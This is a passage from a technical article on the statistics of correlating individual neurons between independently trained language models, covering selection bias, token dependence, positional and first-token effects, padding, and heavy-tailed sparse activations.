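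Combining several comparison models doesn't remove the bias. Gurnee and colleagues average a neuron's best match over four models. For a neuron with no counterpart in any of them, each of the four values is about 4.4 standard errors, and so is their average. Taking the highest value over the four models, as Dalvi and colleagues' score does, enlarges the pool to 393,216 candidates and raises the value to 4.7 standard errors.

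Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use one recording both to choose a brain region and to measure its response. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping" and warn that it distorts results. In a simulation from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, the true response was the same in two conditions. Defining the region from the data under analysis produced a spurious difference between them (p < 0.01), which disappeared when the region was defined from independent data.

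The remedy for neurons is to choose on one half of the data and measure on the other:

1. Divide the documents at random into two halves. Dividing individual tokens would put neighbouring words, which are not independent, on both sides.
2. On the first half, find the best match for every neuron.
3. On the second half, compute r for the chosen pairs only, and report those values.

This works because a chance correlation on the first half does not carry over to the second. A pair with a spurious correlation of 0.14 on 1,000 tokens has an expected correlation of 0 on another 1,000 tokens, with a standard error of 0.03. The second step needs the full table of 9.7 billion pairs for GPT-2 medium, but the third needs only 98,304 running totals of products.

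*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) follows this procedure when comparing networks. It assigns each unit its most correlated partner on training stimuli, then averages the correlations of these pairs on held-out stimuli. Fan, Guo and Hao use a related method to estimate noise in regression, but they also swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two results, so that no data are wasted. When this is done with neurons, a neuron may have a different partner after the swap, and the average then describes the quality of its matches rather than any particular pair.

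The held-out value is biased slightly downward. If the partner chosen on the first half of the data is wrong, the second half estimates that partner's correlation, which is lower than the true best. On average, the true best-match correlation therefore lies between the held-out value and the same-data maximum. Reporting both would show how much the search affects the result, and a wide gap means that the sample is too small to identify partners reliably. At 100 million tokens the two values would be nearly equal for most neurons, so selecting and measuring on the same tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues do, adds little bias.

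### The value, the partner and the count

The figures for a single pair show that r can be estimated accurately from relatively few tokens. Identifying the best match can take far more, because it depends on the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up. Suppose their true correlations with neuron k are 0.60 and 0.58, and they are correlated with each other only through k. For normal data, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is then about 0.84/√n. With 1,000 tokens, the runner-up would have the higher estimate more than a fifth of the time. Identifying the right candidate 97.5% of the time takes about 6,700 tokens.

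The number of tokens needed to tell which of two candidates correlates better with a neuron grows with the inverse square of the gap between their true correlations. With true correlations of 0.600 and 0.598, it would be about 670,000, although far fewer would be enough to estimate either correlation to two decimal places. For a neuron with no counterpart, thousands of candidates may have nearly equal correlations, and the best match may keep changing at any practical sample size. This instability does little harm if the question is how well the best candidate matches, but it matters a great deal if the researcher goes on to study that particular partner.

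The number of neurons that pass a threshold can stay about the same as the sample grows, even while the list of neurons that pass changes. Suppose a study counts neurons whose best match is above 0.5, and that 1,000 neurons have true values spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.50 and another 1,000 between 0.50 and 0.55. On 1,000 tokens, if each neuron has one clear partner, about 190 of the lower group pass by chance and about 190 of the upper group fail. The count is about right, but almost a fifth of the neurons counted have true values below 0.5. With 100,000 tokens, about 19 neurons in each group would be misclassified. If more neurons lie just below the threshold than just above it, the errors do not cancel and a small sample gives too high a count.

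When Dravid and colleagues compared real and generated images, the number of matches differed by only 7%. The overlap between the two sets, calculated as the number of matches in both divided by the number in at least one, was 0.8. This implies that only about 86 of every 100 matches on real images also appeared on generated ones.

The mutual best-match rule that Dravid and colleagues use has no minimum r, so some pairs will always satisfy it. If the correlations in a table of N × N neurons were independent random numbers, each would be the highest in both its row and its column with probability 1/(2N − 1), and about N/2 pairs would satisfy the rule. But when Dravid and colleagues shuffled the token positions of one model, which destroys any true match, only about 20 to 100 pairs satisfied it, presumably because a few neurons were the best match for very many others.

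They also relaxed the rule by accepting pairs in which each neuron was among the other's k best matches. A candidate that drops from first to second place in a near tie still counts under the relaxed rule, which produced more pairs.

### The 2026 sweeps over tokens and images

Dravid and colleagues tested how the matches depend on sample size. For language models, they compared EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B with Meta's OPT-6.7B, which is nearly the same size. Each has 524,288 MLP neurons, with 16,384 in each of its 32 layers. They drew random sequences from the Pile's validation set and repeated the whole matching procedure on samples totaling from 1,000 to 100 million tokens. At each scale they counted the mutual best matches and measured their overlap with those from the previous scale.

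The set of matches became more stable as the number of tokens grew. The main experiments used 10 million tokens to balance stability against the amount of computation, which suggests that the set was still changing somewhat at that point.

The formulas above indicate what to expect at each scale if tokens were independent and activations normally distributed. The last column is the gap between two candidates' correlations at which the search would pick the better one 97.5% of the time, for correlations near 0.6.

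| Tokens | Expected best of 524,288 unrelated candidates | Gap to the runner-up that the sample resolves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 1 million | 0.0047 | 0.0016 |
| 10 million | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| 100 million | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

On these figures, spurious matches should be negligible from about a million tokens onward. Changes in the set beyond that would have to come from near ties, from dependence between tokens, or from neurons that are active too rarely for even a large sample to estimate their correlations accurately. For example, a neuron that responds to one token in a million is active on about ten tokens in a sample of 10 million.

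The overlap between results at two successive sample sizes mainly tests the smaller sample. If the larger sample has ten times as many tokens, its errors are about three times smaller, so most of the disagreement comes from the smaller one. The overlap between the sets at 10 million and 100 million tokens is therefore the relevant figure for judging the choice of 10 million. That figure is for a single pair of models, though. The largest models in the study have about four times as many neurons, which makes near ties for the best match more likely, so their matches may be less stable at the same number of tokens.

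The image sweep used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and a version of OpenCLIP, which learns to associate images with captions. Dravid and colleagues increased the number of generated images from 1 to 50,000. By 50,000 images, the number of matches had levelled off and the overlap between successive sets was close to 1, a clearer sign of convergence than they report for language. At roughly 200 to 250 positions per image, 50,000 images provide 10 to 13 million list entries, about as many as the main language experiments had. The clearer convergence may be partly because the image models are much smaller than the two language models.

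The study's main result is that the number of matches grows as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. This result is less sensitive to sample size than the individual matches are. Dravid and colleagues checked their explanation of the trend on artificial networks, for which they knew the correct exponent. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 inputs, the matching procedure recovered that exponent to within about 0.05. Those inputs were independent and the underlying features were normally distributed, so the test doesn't show that 1,000 tokens of real text would be enough.

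## Sequence length, token dependence and position effects

The inputs to those artificial networks were independent of one another, but real text comes in sequences of related tokens. The sequence length L affects the correlation in two ways. First, tokens from the same text tend to resemble each other, so n of them carry less information than n independent tokens, and r has a larger error. Second, L determines which positions the sample contains. For example, the first tokens of sequences make up 1/16 of the sample when L is 16 and 1/1,024 when L is 1,024. This can change the value that r converges to, and collecting more tokens at the same L does not remove the effect.

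### Effective sample size

A neuron's autocorrelation at lag k, ρ(k), is the correlation between its activation at one token and its activation k tokens later. It stays high over long lags for a neuron that is active throughout French passages, and is close to zero for one that responds to scattered single words.

Take unrelated neurons x and y in two networks, standardised as before so that r is roughly the average of n products xᵢyᵢ. The variance of r is

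Var(r) ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[xᵢyᵢxⱼyⱼ]

Since x and y are independent, each term splits into E[xᵢxⱼ] × E[yᵢyⱼ]. This equals ρx(k)ρy(k) for two tokens that are k apart in the same sequence, and 0 for tokens in different sequences. A sequence contributes L terms at lag 0, where each token pairs with itself, and 2(L − k) terms at lag k. Adding these up over n/L sequences gives

Var(r) ≈ (1/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρx(k) ρy(k)]

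with k running from 1 to L − 1. Independent tokens would give 1/n, so the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρx(k) ρy(k))

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the formula to 1946 and a simpler version, by the statistician M. S. Bartlett, to 1935.

The effective sample shrinks only if both neurons are autocorrelated, because its size depends on the product of their autocorrelations. Suppose x keeps one value for a whole 512-token document while y varies independently from token to token. Chance agreements and disagreements between x and y then mostly cancel. If y also keeps one value throughout, the same chance agreement or disagreement is repeated 512 times.

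With a million tokens, if both neurons have an autocorrelation of 0.95^k at lag k, the products are 0.9025^k and the denominator is about 19.5 for very long sequences, which leaves about 51,000 effective tokens. If both neurons are instead constant within each 512-token document, every ρ(k) is 1 and the denominator is exactly 512, which leaves 1,953 effective tokens, one per document. The highest of 98,304 chance correlations is about 4.4 standard errors, so in this second case it rises to about 0.10, from 0.0044 for a million independent tokens.

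| Sequence length | Effective tokens per million, lag-one autocorrelation 0.95 | Effective tokens per million, constant within each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 101,000 | 62,500 |
| 128 | 55,000 | 7,813 |
| 512 | 52,000 | 1,953 |
| 1,024 | 52,000 | 977 |

For a fixed number of tokens, shorter sequences therefore give a more precise r, and the gain is large for very persistent neurons. This only works if the sequences come from different documents. If one long document is cut into 16-token pieces, the pieces share a topic, and the formula would wrongly treat them as independent.

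The value of 0.10 assumes that all the candidates are as persistent as the neuron being matched. If only 1% were, the best chance correlation among those 983 would be about 0.07, still far above the 0.0044 from the other 99%. A persistent neuron's spurious partners will therefore tend to be persistent too, and a researcher could easily conclude that the neuron and its partner track the same topic. Larger samples reduce the problem. In the worst case, the best chance correlation would be about 0.045 with 5 million tokens and 0.01 with the 100 million that Gurnee and colleagues used, in sequences of 512.

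### How persistent activations are in language models

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured autocorrelation in five language models, the largest being Gemma 2 9B, on Wikipedia articles and the Pile. They averaged the dot product between a layer's activation vectors at two positions a given distance apart. This average falls as the distance grows but levels off at a plateau above zero, which is higher in deeper layers. When they shuffled the tokens within each sequence, only the plateau remained, and subtracting each sequence's mean activation removed it. The plateau is thus an offset shared by the whole sequence, which appears as covariance between documents in the law of total covariance.

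Even a low autocorrelation plateau matters in long sequences, because it contributes at every lag. Suppose two unrelated neurons each have a plateau of 0.1 and no other autocorrelation. The product of the plateaus is only 0.01, but with 512-token sequences the denominator is 6.1, so a million tokens are equivalent to about 164,000 independent tokens. With 2,048-token sequences, they are equivalent to about 47,000.

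These measurements describe whole layers, and single neurons may differ a lot. A sparse autoencoder decomposes a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active on any token. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained a version that learns how long each feature persists, using Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Most features were short-lived, but a few lasted a long time. If MLP neurons are similar, dependence between tokens hardly affects most neuron pairs but seriously affects a few, so quoting one effective sample size for a whole study would be misleading.

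Measuring this directly would take relatively few running totals. For GPT-2 medium and sequences of 512 tokens, the autocorrelations of every neuron at every lag need about 50 million, compared with 9.7 billion for the correlations between two copies of the model.

### Corrections from brain imaging

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with functional MRI, which records a slowly varying blood-oxygen signal from each region of the brain. Afyouni et al. correlated the signal from one region in one person with the signals from 114 regions in another person, both scanned at rest. There should be no real relationship between the two people's signals, so a test at the 5% level should flag about six regions by chance. The standard test flagged 40, and after a correction for autocorrelation it flagged three.

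Their simulations confirm that the false-positive rate depends on the product of the two series' autocorrelations. The standard test's rate stayed near 5% as long as at least one series had no autocorrelation, but it could approach 50% when both were strongly autocorrelated.

Some of the findings about corrections from the brain data apply directly to text. Methods that assumed one common autocorrelation for all regions controlled false positives poorly, while the formula above, which uses each pair's own autocorrelations, kept the false positive rate close to 5%. Luo and colleagues found a wide spread of persistence, which is a reason to expect the same with neurons. Bartlett's 1935 version, which assumes a steady geometric decay, also did badly on the brain data, and it would do badly on any neuron whose autocorrelation levels off instead of continuing to decay.

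A shortcut from Medrano and colleagues looks unsuitable for the same reason. They estimate the effective sample size from how much each signal changes between neighbouring points:

n_eff ≈ n √( (var(Δx) + var(Δy)) / 2π )

for signals with standard deviation 1. This is fast, and accurate for the smooth signals they designed it for, such as recordings of arm movements. For the two neurons with lag-one autocorrelation 0.95 it gives about 178,000 effective tokens per million, more than three times too many.

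A brain scan is a single series of perhaps a thousand points, so its estimated autocorrelations are noisy, and the noise adds up over many lags. This problem should be much smaller with text, because text samples contain thousands of sequences and averaging over them removes most of the noise.

The formula was derived for unrelated neurons. Afyouni and colleagues found that it overestimated the standard deviation of r by more than 30% for series with a true correlation of 0.5. Their method adds terms for the correlation of one series with earlier and later values of the other, and its bias was mostly within 5% for series of 200 points or more.

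All these methods also assume stationarity, meaning that the statistics are the same throughout a sequence, but language model activations violate this assumption. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the autocorrelation of activations in two pretrained models changed noticeably with position in the sequence, and that activations on the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation.

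Another option is prewhitening, which removes the predictable part of each series before correlating. According to the brain-imaging study, r then describes the relationship between the unpredictable remainders instead of the original series. Prewhitening would remove most of the signal shared by two neurons that stay active through every legal document.

Text offers a simpler solution because it comes in many separate documents. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, note that independent repetitions of an experiment make valid tests possible where shuffling individual time points doesn't, since shuffling destroys the autocorrelation. Documents can play the part of repetitions. For a chosen pair of neurons, with standardised activations, compute for each document d

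e_d = Σ [xᵢyᵢ − r(xᵢ² + yᵢ²)/2]

over its tokens. The standard error of r is then approximately √(Σ e_d²)/n. If tokens are independent and normally distributed, this reduces to the usual (1 − r²)/√n. It requires no estimate of autocorrelation and no stationarity, only many independent documents, none of which dominates the sum. It is too expensive for every pair in a best-match search but easy for the pairs that a researcher goes on to report.

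### Neurons that respond to position

Autocorrelation makes the estimate of r less certain without biasing it. Token position can, however, bias the estimate, because two otherwise unrelated neurons may both respond to it.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched for neurons whose activation depends on a token's position. They studied OPT, Meta's family of models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using 2,048-token sequences of encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. For each neuron, they calculated the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron was active, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They classified neurons above 0.05 as positional.

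Voita et al. found neurons that activated only on the first few tokens of a sequence, whatever the text was. Others were active only before or only after a certain position, and some switched on and off at regular intervals. The second layer of the smallest model has ten of these periodic neurons, whose active ranges are shifted copies of each other and together cover every position. The largest models have no periodic neurons and seem to encode position less explicitly.

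Gurnee and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-2 and found similar neurons, concentrated in the first three layers. These neurons are among those that recur in independently trained copies, so the similarity between the networks is real, but its measured size depends on sequence length.

Suppose two neurons in different networks are independent with variance 1, except that both have activations 2 units higher on the first 64 tokens. If p is the share of tokens in that range and h is the size of the rise, the covariance is h²p(1 − p) and

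r = h²p(1 − p) / (1 + h²p(1 − p))

With sequences of 64 tokens or fewer, every token is in the range, so the rise is constant and r is 0. For the same neurons, r is 0.50 at 128 tokens, 0.30 at 512 and 0.19 at 1,024.

### The first token

The same formula gives much larger correlations when the rise is large and confined to one token. Let the two otherwise independent neurons both jump by 30 on the first token of each sequence, so that h = 30 and p = 1/L:

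| Sequence length | r with the first token | r without it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.47 | 0 |

In sequences of 512 tokens, the first token accounts for fewer than 0.2% of the entries, yet it produces a correlation of 0.64, which most researchers would take as a clear match. More data doesn't lower this value, because 0.64 is the true correlation over the pooled tokens. This could hide the effect of fine-tuning in a same-index comparison. A neuron that kept its jump on the first token would still show r = 0.64 even if its activations on the other tokens had become unrelated to their former values.

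A first-token jump in only one of the neurons lowers the correlation and can hide a real match. If two neurons correlate at 0.8 on ordinary tokens and one of them also jumps by 30 on the first token, that neuron's variance at sequence length 512 rises from 1 to 2.75, and r falls to 0.48.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in the vectors passed between layers can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these entries appear on the starting token and on the first full stop or newline, and their values are nearly the same for any input. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced them to the MLP neurons of one early layer (layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B). Setting the incoming weights of the five most extreme neurons to zero cut Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on five tasks from 73% to 39%. But if a neuron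 takes the same extreme value at the start of every text, that value gives no information about what the text contains.

In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and his colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the BOS token, and found that most of the neurons with the largest weights respond to it. Many of the 105 seem to be near-duplicates. The researchers dropped BOS tokens before correlating neurons, so agreement on that token cannot have raised their reported correlations. In OPT, many neurons activate mostly on the BOS token, and Voita and colleagues left it out when they looked for neurons that detect particular words.

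Deleting BOS tokens is not always enough, because models differ in what triggers the extreme values. Oh and colleagues report that in Llama-2 the trigger is the starting position, not the BOS token itself, so in text without a BOS token the extreme values appear on the first ordinary word. In Mistral-7B, they appear on the BOS token if there is one at the start and otherwise on the first full stop. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), extreme values that hardly depend on the input also appear in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token.

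A safer procedure is to drop the first position of every sequence, whatever token is there, and then look for other places where a neuron's largest activations cluster. Researchers could also subtract each neuron's mean at each position before correlating. This removes a constant first-token jump and any other effect of position on the mean, but not a jump on the first full stop, whose position varies. GPT-2 medium needs about 50 million means per model (98,304 neurons × 512 positions). Like subtracting document means, this also removes real signal, so two genuine position neurons would lose most of their correlation. Reporting r with and without the adjustment would show how much of a match comes from position.

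### Short contexts and padding

Early tokens differ from later ones partly because little or no text precedes them. A neuron that tracks the subject of a document or an open quotation cannot do so at the first position. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe activations grows steadily with position, which suggests that the model represents more and more about the text.

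Positions with fewer than 50 tokens before them make up 78% of a sample of 64-token sequences, 10% at 512 tokens and 5% at 1,024. Short sequences therefore give more weight to responses to individual words, which would probably favour neurons that detect particular tokens and could understate the agreement between neurons that depend on long context. When Gurnee and his co-authors studied how certain neurons affect attention, they used only tokens from the second half of each sequence to avoid spurious effects of short contexts, but they included both halves when computing correlations.

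Padding tokens are a more obvious hazard if they stay in the lists. A neuron's activation on padding tokens is often nearly constant, and it generally differs from the neuron's average on real ones. Consider sentences of 15 tokens in a batch of length 64, where 77% of the entries are padding. Two neurons are independent with variance 1 on real tokens, and on padding both take a constant value that is h units from their mean on real text. If p is now the share of padding, the correlation is

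r = h²p / (1 + h²p)

This is 0.43 for h = 1 and 0.75 for h = 2. If the two neurons shift in opposite directions, r has the same magnitude but is negative. Padding also inflates the token count, more than fourfold in this example, so a calculated standard error would be too small.

Setting the activations on padding to zero does not have the same effect as deleting those rows, because the zeros are also constant and appear at the same places in both lists.

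### A sweep of sequence length

No published study appears to have varied sequence length while correlating neurons between networks. Gurnee and his co-authors used 512-token sequences throughout, and Dravid and colleagues varied the number of tokens instead. The closest experiment used a single network. Luo and her co-authors trained autoencoders on sequences of 32 to 512 tokens, keeping the number of tokens per training step fixed, and the learned features had a similar spread of persistence at each length. This is weak evidence that sequence length doesn't affect persistence, but the experiment didn't test whether neurons in two networks match.

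The missing experiment would hold the total number of tokens fixed and vary the length. With two copies of GPT-2 medium and 10 million tokens, the lengths could be 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, the last being the longest input the model accepts:

| Sequence length | Sequences needed for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 16 | 625,000 |
| 64 | 156,250 |
| 256 | 39,063 |
| 1,024 | 9,766 |

Each sequence should start at the beginning of a different document, and all the documents should have at least 1,024 tokens. Otherwise the long sequences would come only from long documents, such as books and court opinions, and a change in the type of text would look like an effect of length. The total number of tokens should be the same at every sequence length, because using the same number of sequences would give the longest setting 64 times as many tokens as the shortest and confuse length with sample size.

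The researcher should choose each neuron's partner on separate documents and keep it the same at all lengths, so that r always refers to the same pair. A second search at each length would show whether the best match changes. The researcher would compute every correlation with and without the first token, and take standard errors over documents. Correlations that fall steeply with length and vanish without the first token would suggest jumps like the one in the example.

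In this design, longer sequences still contain different words as well as more context. To keep the words the same, a researcher could run the last 16 tokens of each 1,024-token passage through both models with 0, 48, 240 and 1,008 of the preceding tokens, and correlate activations on those 16 tokens only. Passages from 62,500 documents would supply a million such tokens. Changes in r would then come from the amount of context or from the tokens' positions, which change along with it. In GPT-2, a researcher could separate these two effects by giving the 16 tokens their original position numbers in every run, although GPT-2 was not trained on sequences that start at a later position.

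## Skewed, sparse and heavy-tailed activations

Many neurons are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, and a jump on the first token is an extreme case of this. A small share of the sample therefore largely determines r. This makes r less certain than the usual formula implies, increases the correlations that arise by chance, and often prevents r from getting close to 1.

### What r requires and what its error bars require

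The sample correlation r converges to the true correlation as the sample grows, provided only that both neurons' activations have finite, nonzero variance. This holds for skewed variables as well as normal ones (Welz, Doebler and Pauly, 2020, *Fisher transformation based Confidence Intervals of Correlations in Fixed- and Random-Effects Meta-Analysis*).

The finite-variance condition always holds for a transformer neuron, because the vector that enters the MLP is normalised, which limits the size of every activation. *Degree-degree correlations in random graphs with heavy-tailed degrees* (2012) reports simulations of non-negative variables with infinite variance and a strong negative dependence. The average sample r was −0.48 for 10 observations but −0.0015 for 100,000, because a few huge values dominated the calculation. A rank correlation stayed clearly negative.

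If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is negative on every token in the sample, its activation is always 0, so its variance is zero and the formula for r divides zero by zero. Voita and colleagues call such neurons dead. They found many in the early layers of the OPT models, which use ReLU, and more in the larger models. Whether a neuron appears dead also depends on the sample. A neuron that is active on one token in a million has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of a million tokens.

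A study should therefore state whether dead neurons count towards the total when reporting the share of neurons with a match. Dead neurons can also disrupt the matching itself. The numerical library NumPy returns an undefined maximum for any list that contains an undefined value, so a single dead candidate could leave every neuron in the other network without a defined best match.

The problem is harder to see with GELU. If all of a neuron's pre-activations lie between −5 and −4, its activations lie between about −0.00013 and −0.000001. These activations have almost no effect on the next layer, but they vary, so r is defined. Since r does not depend on scale, these tiny fluctuations count as much as the activations of any other neuron.

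Pearson correlation also measures only linear association. Suppose a gated neuron has activations of 6 and −6 equally often and 0 otherwise, and a second neuron's activation is always the absolute value of the first's. The first activation fully determines the second, but r is 0 because the positive and negative products cancel.

Error bars for a correlation coefficient require stronger assumptions than the coefficient itself. Both the standard error (1 − r²)/√n and the intervals from Fisher's z transform are valid only if the two variables are jointly normal. Welz et al. tested intervals based on this standard error with samples of 20 to 100 observations from a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail. The 95% intervals contained the true correlation only 53% to 80% of the time. More data doesn't solve this, because the formula gives the wrong standard error at any sample size.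 According to *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, coverage can be arbitrarily poor without normality.

### Which neurons are far from normal

Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of a distribution. Both are computed from standardized values, which are the original values minus their mean, divided by their standard deviation. Skew is the average of the cubed standardized values, and kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Rare, large positive values raise both.

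Gurnee and colleagues computed skew and kurtosis over 100 million tokens for every neuron in two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M. They called a neuron "universal" if its best matches in other copies of the model were much stronger than a random baseline. Universal neurons had very high skew and kurtosis, and tended to have large negative biases, which keep the pre-activation below zero on most tokens. The other neurons usually had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a normal distribution. Neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens mostly had weak matches.

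The formulas that assume normality therefore work worst for the neurons of most interest in a correlation study. They don't work for all the others either. Gurnee et al. measured the shape of the pre-activations but computed r on the activations, and ReLU turns a standard normal pre-activation into an activation with a skew of 1.6 and a kurtosis of 5.4. If the pre-activation has a mean of −2 instead of 0, the neuron is active on 2.3% of tokens and the kurtosis of its activation is about 190. GELU gives a lower kurtosis because its small negative outputs add some ordinary variation, but the kurtosis is still far above the 3 of a normal distribution.

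### The standard error without normality

Archakov and Hansen (2026), in *The Generalized Fisher Transformation*, give the large-sample covariance of sample correlations for independent observations of any shape with finite fourth moments. For a single pair of neurons it reduces to

Var(r) ≈ (1/n) × [μ₂₂(1 + r²/2) + (r²/4)(μ₄₀ + μ₀₄) − r(μ₃₁ + μ₁₃)]

Here x and y are the two neurons' standardised activations, and μⱼₖ is the average of xʲyᵏ, so μ₄₀ and μ₀₄ are the kurtoses of x and y.

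For jointly normal activations, μ₂₂ = 1 + 2r², μ₄₀ = μ₀₄ = 3 and μ₃₁ = μ₁₃ = 3r. Substituting these moments gives a variance of (1 − r²)²/n, the square of the usual standard error.

If the neurons are independent, r is 0 and only the μ₂₂ term of the variance remains. μ₂₂ equals the average of x² times the average of y², which is 1, so the variance is 1/n however heavy the tails are. The variance can be larger if the neurons are uncorrelated but dependent. For example, if two gated neurons are active on the same 1% of tokens and their signs agree half the time, their correlation is 0 but μ₂₂ is 100, so the standard error is ten times what it would be for independent neurons.

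Heavy tails usually increase the error in the estimated correlation between related neurons. Archakov and Hansen show that for elliptical data, whose joint density has elliptical contours like those of the normal, they multiply the variance of the estimate by the kurtosis divided by 3. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 9, so the standard error is √3, or about 1.7, times the normal value. In *Asymptotics of the two-stage spatial sign correlation* (2015), confidence intervals based on r needed about 100 observations to be accurate for normal data and about 500 for this t distribution. Activations that are zero on most tokens and positive on a few are far from elliptical, so they need the full formula.

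Take two neurons that are simply on or off. Each fires, meaning that its activation is above zero, on 1 token in 10,000, and when one fires the other does too 70% of the time. Their correlation is 0.70. Standardised, a firing has a value of about 100, so the kurtosis is about 100⁴/10,000 = 10,000. The other moments follow in the same way:

1. μ₄₀ and μ₀₄ are 10,000 each, and μ₂₂, μ₃₁ and μ₁₃ are 7,000 each.
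2. The first term is 7,000 × 1.245 = 8,715.
3. The second is 0.1225 × 20,000 = 2,450.
4. The third is −0.7 × 14,000 = −9,800.
5. The sum is 1,365. For a million tokens the variance is 0.001365 and the standard error is 0.037.

The formula for normally distributed activations gives a standard error of 0.0005, which is 72 times too small. The error depends on how many times each neuron fires, which is only about 100 in a million tokens. For on/off neurons with equal and low firing rates, the variance of the estimated correlation r is approximately r(1 − r)(1 − r/2) divided by the number of firings per neuron.

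| Firings of each neuron | Tokens needed at 1 firing in 10,000 | Standard error at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 0.0037 |

Estimating this correlation to within ±0.01 requires about 5,200 firings, or 52 million tokens at one firing per 10,000 tokens. Normally distributed neurons with the same correlation would need about 10,000 tokens. Real firings also vary in strength, which usually increases the error because the few strongest firings have the most influence on the estimate.

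Researchers don't need to compute the five moments separately, because the bracket in the formula is the average of [xy − r(x² + y²)/2]² over tokens. The standard error over documents uses the same expression but sums xy − r(x² + y²)/2 within each document before squaring, so it allows for both heavy tails and dependence between tokens. This estimate becomes unreliable if a neuron fires in only a handful of documents.

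### Chance coincidences between rare neurons

Searching for matches among rarely active neurons can produce spurious correlations that even a correct standard error does not reveal. Suppose neuron k and every candidate in the other network each fire on 1 token in 100,000, and no candidate is related to neuron k. In a million tokens, each neuron fires about 10 times. The chance that a given candidate fires on the same token as neuron k is about 10 × 10/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. If they share one token, r is about 0.1 because one of ten firings coincides.

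The standard error of r for independent neurons is still 1/√n = 0.001, but the estimates are almost exactly 0 for 9,999 candidates in 10,000 and about 0.1, or 100 standard errors, for the remaining one. With 98,304 candidates, about ten will fire on one of the same tokens as neuron k by chance, so neuron k's best match will have a correlation of about 0.1, where normal theory predicts 0.0044.

| Firings of each neuron in a million tokens | Added to r by each shared token | Typical best match among 98,304 unrelated candidates |
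|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

The chance maximum approaches its value for normally distributed activations as the number of firings grows, but it is much higher below 10 firings. If every neuron fired exactly once, about one in ten would have a candidate that fired on the same token, giving r = 1. Differences in activation strength have a similar effect. If two neurons each have one activation that is much larger than the rest, and the two happen to fall on the same token, r will be close to 1 however often the neurons fire elsewhere.

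Extreme values also distort correlations in measurements of gene activity. Hardin, Mitani and colleagues (2007), in *A robust measure of correlation between two genes on a microarray*, examined all pairs of the 1,000 most variable genes in a yeast dataset with 25 samples. In some pairs, a single extreme value produced a high Pearson correlation. In others, an extreme value hid a strong relationship or reversed the sign of the correlation. They worried most about the spurious high correlations, since these would lead researchers to group unrelated genes.

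Choosing partners on one half of the documents and measuring r on the other removes chance coincidences here too. A simpler safeguard is to count the tokens on which both neurons fire and ignore pairs with fewer than, say, ten. If each neuron fires up to 1,000 times in a million independent tokens, an unrelated pair reaches ten shared tokens less than once in 9 million cases. However, this threshold excludes neurons that fire too rarely for the sample size, and the neurons that recur across networks tend to fire rarely. Increasing the sample is better where possible. With the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, a neuron that fires on 1 token in 100,000 has 1,000 firings, and the highest correlation it reaches by chance is typically only 0.002.

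### The highest value r can reach

Two neurons can have r = 1 only if one's activations are a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. If their distributions have different shapes, the ceiling is lower, sometimes much lower. For two on/off neurons that fire on a share p and a smaller share q of tokens, r is highest when the rarer neuron fires only on tokens where the other one also fires:

r_max = √( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

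With p = 1% and q = 0.1%, the ceiling is 0.31. This limit would apply, for example, to a neuron that fires on Japanese place names and one in another network that fires only on Osaka, even if both fired without error. For small p and q the ceiling is approximately √(q/p), so on/off neurons whose firing rates differ by more than a factor of four cannot reach r = 0.5, which researchers often use as a threshold.

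When activations vary in strength, a researcher can find the highest possible correlation between two neurons by sorting each neuron's list separately and correlating the sorted lists. In "She left Oslo for Rome", the sorted lists are 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 0, 0, 2, 3, 5. Their correlation is 11/12, the same as in the original order, so the two neurons agree as closely as their distributions allow.

The correlation between two rarely firing neurons also has a lower limit close to zero. If two on/off neurons each fire on 1% of tokens and never on the same one, r = −0.01. The lack of strong negative correlations in a best-match search therefore doesn't show whether such neurons are mutually exclusive.

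Psychologists encounter the ceiling when they correlate answers to yes/no questions. *Overfactoring in rating scale data* considers two such questions that reflect a common underlying trait. The correlation between the answers depends on how strong the trait must be for a person to answer "yes". It is highest when about half of the people answer "yes" to each question, and it falls most when the two questions are skewed in opposite directions. If the underlying scores correlate at 0.5, the answers correlate at only 0.33 even in the best case.

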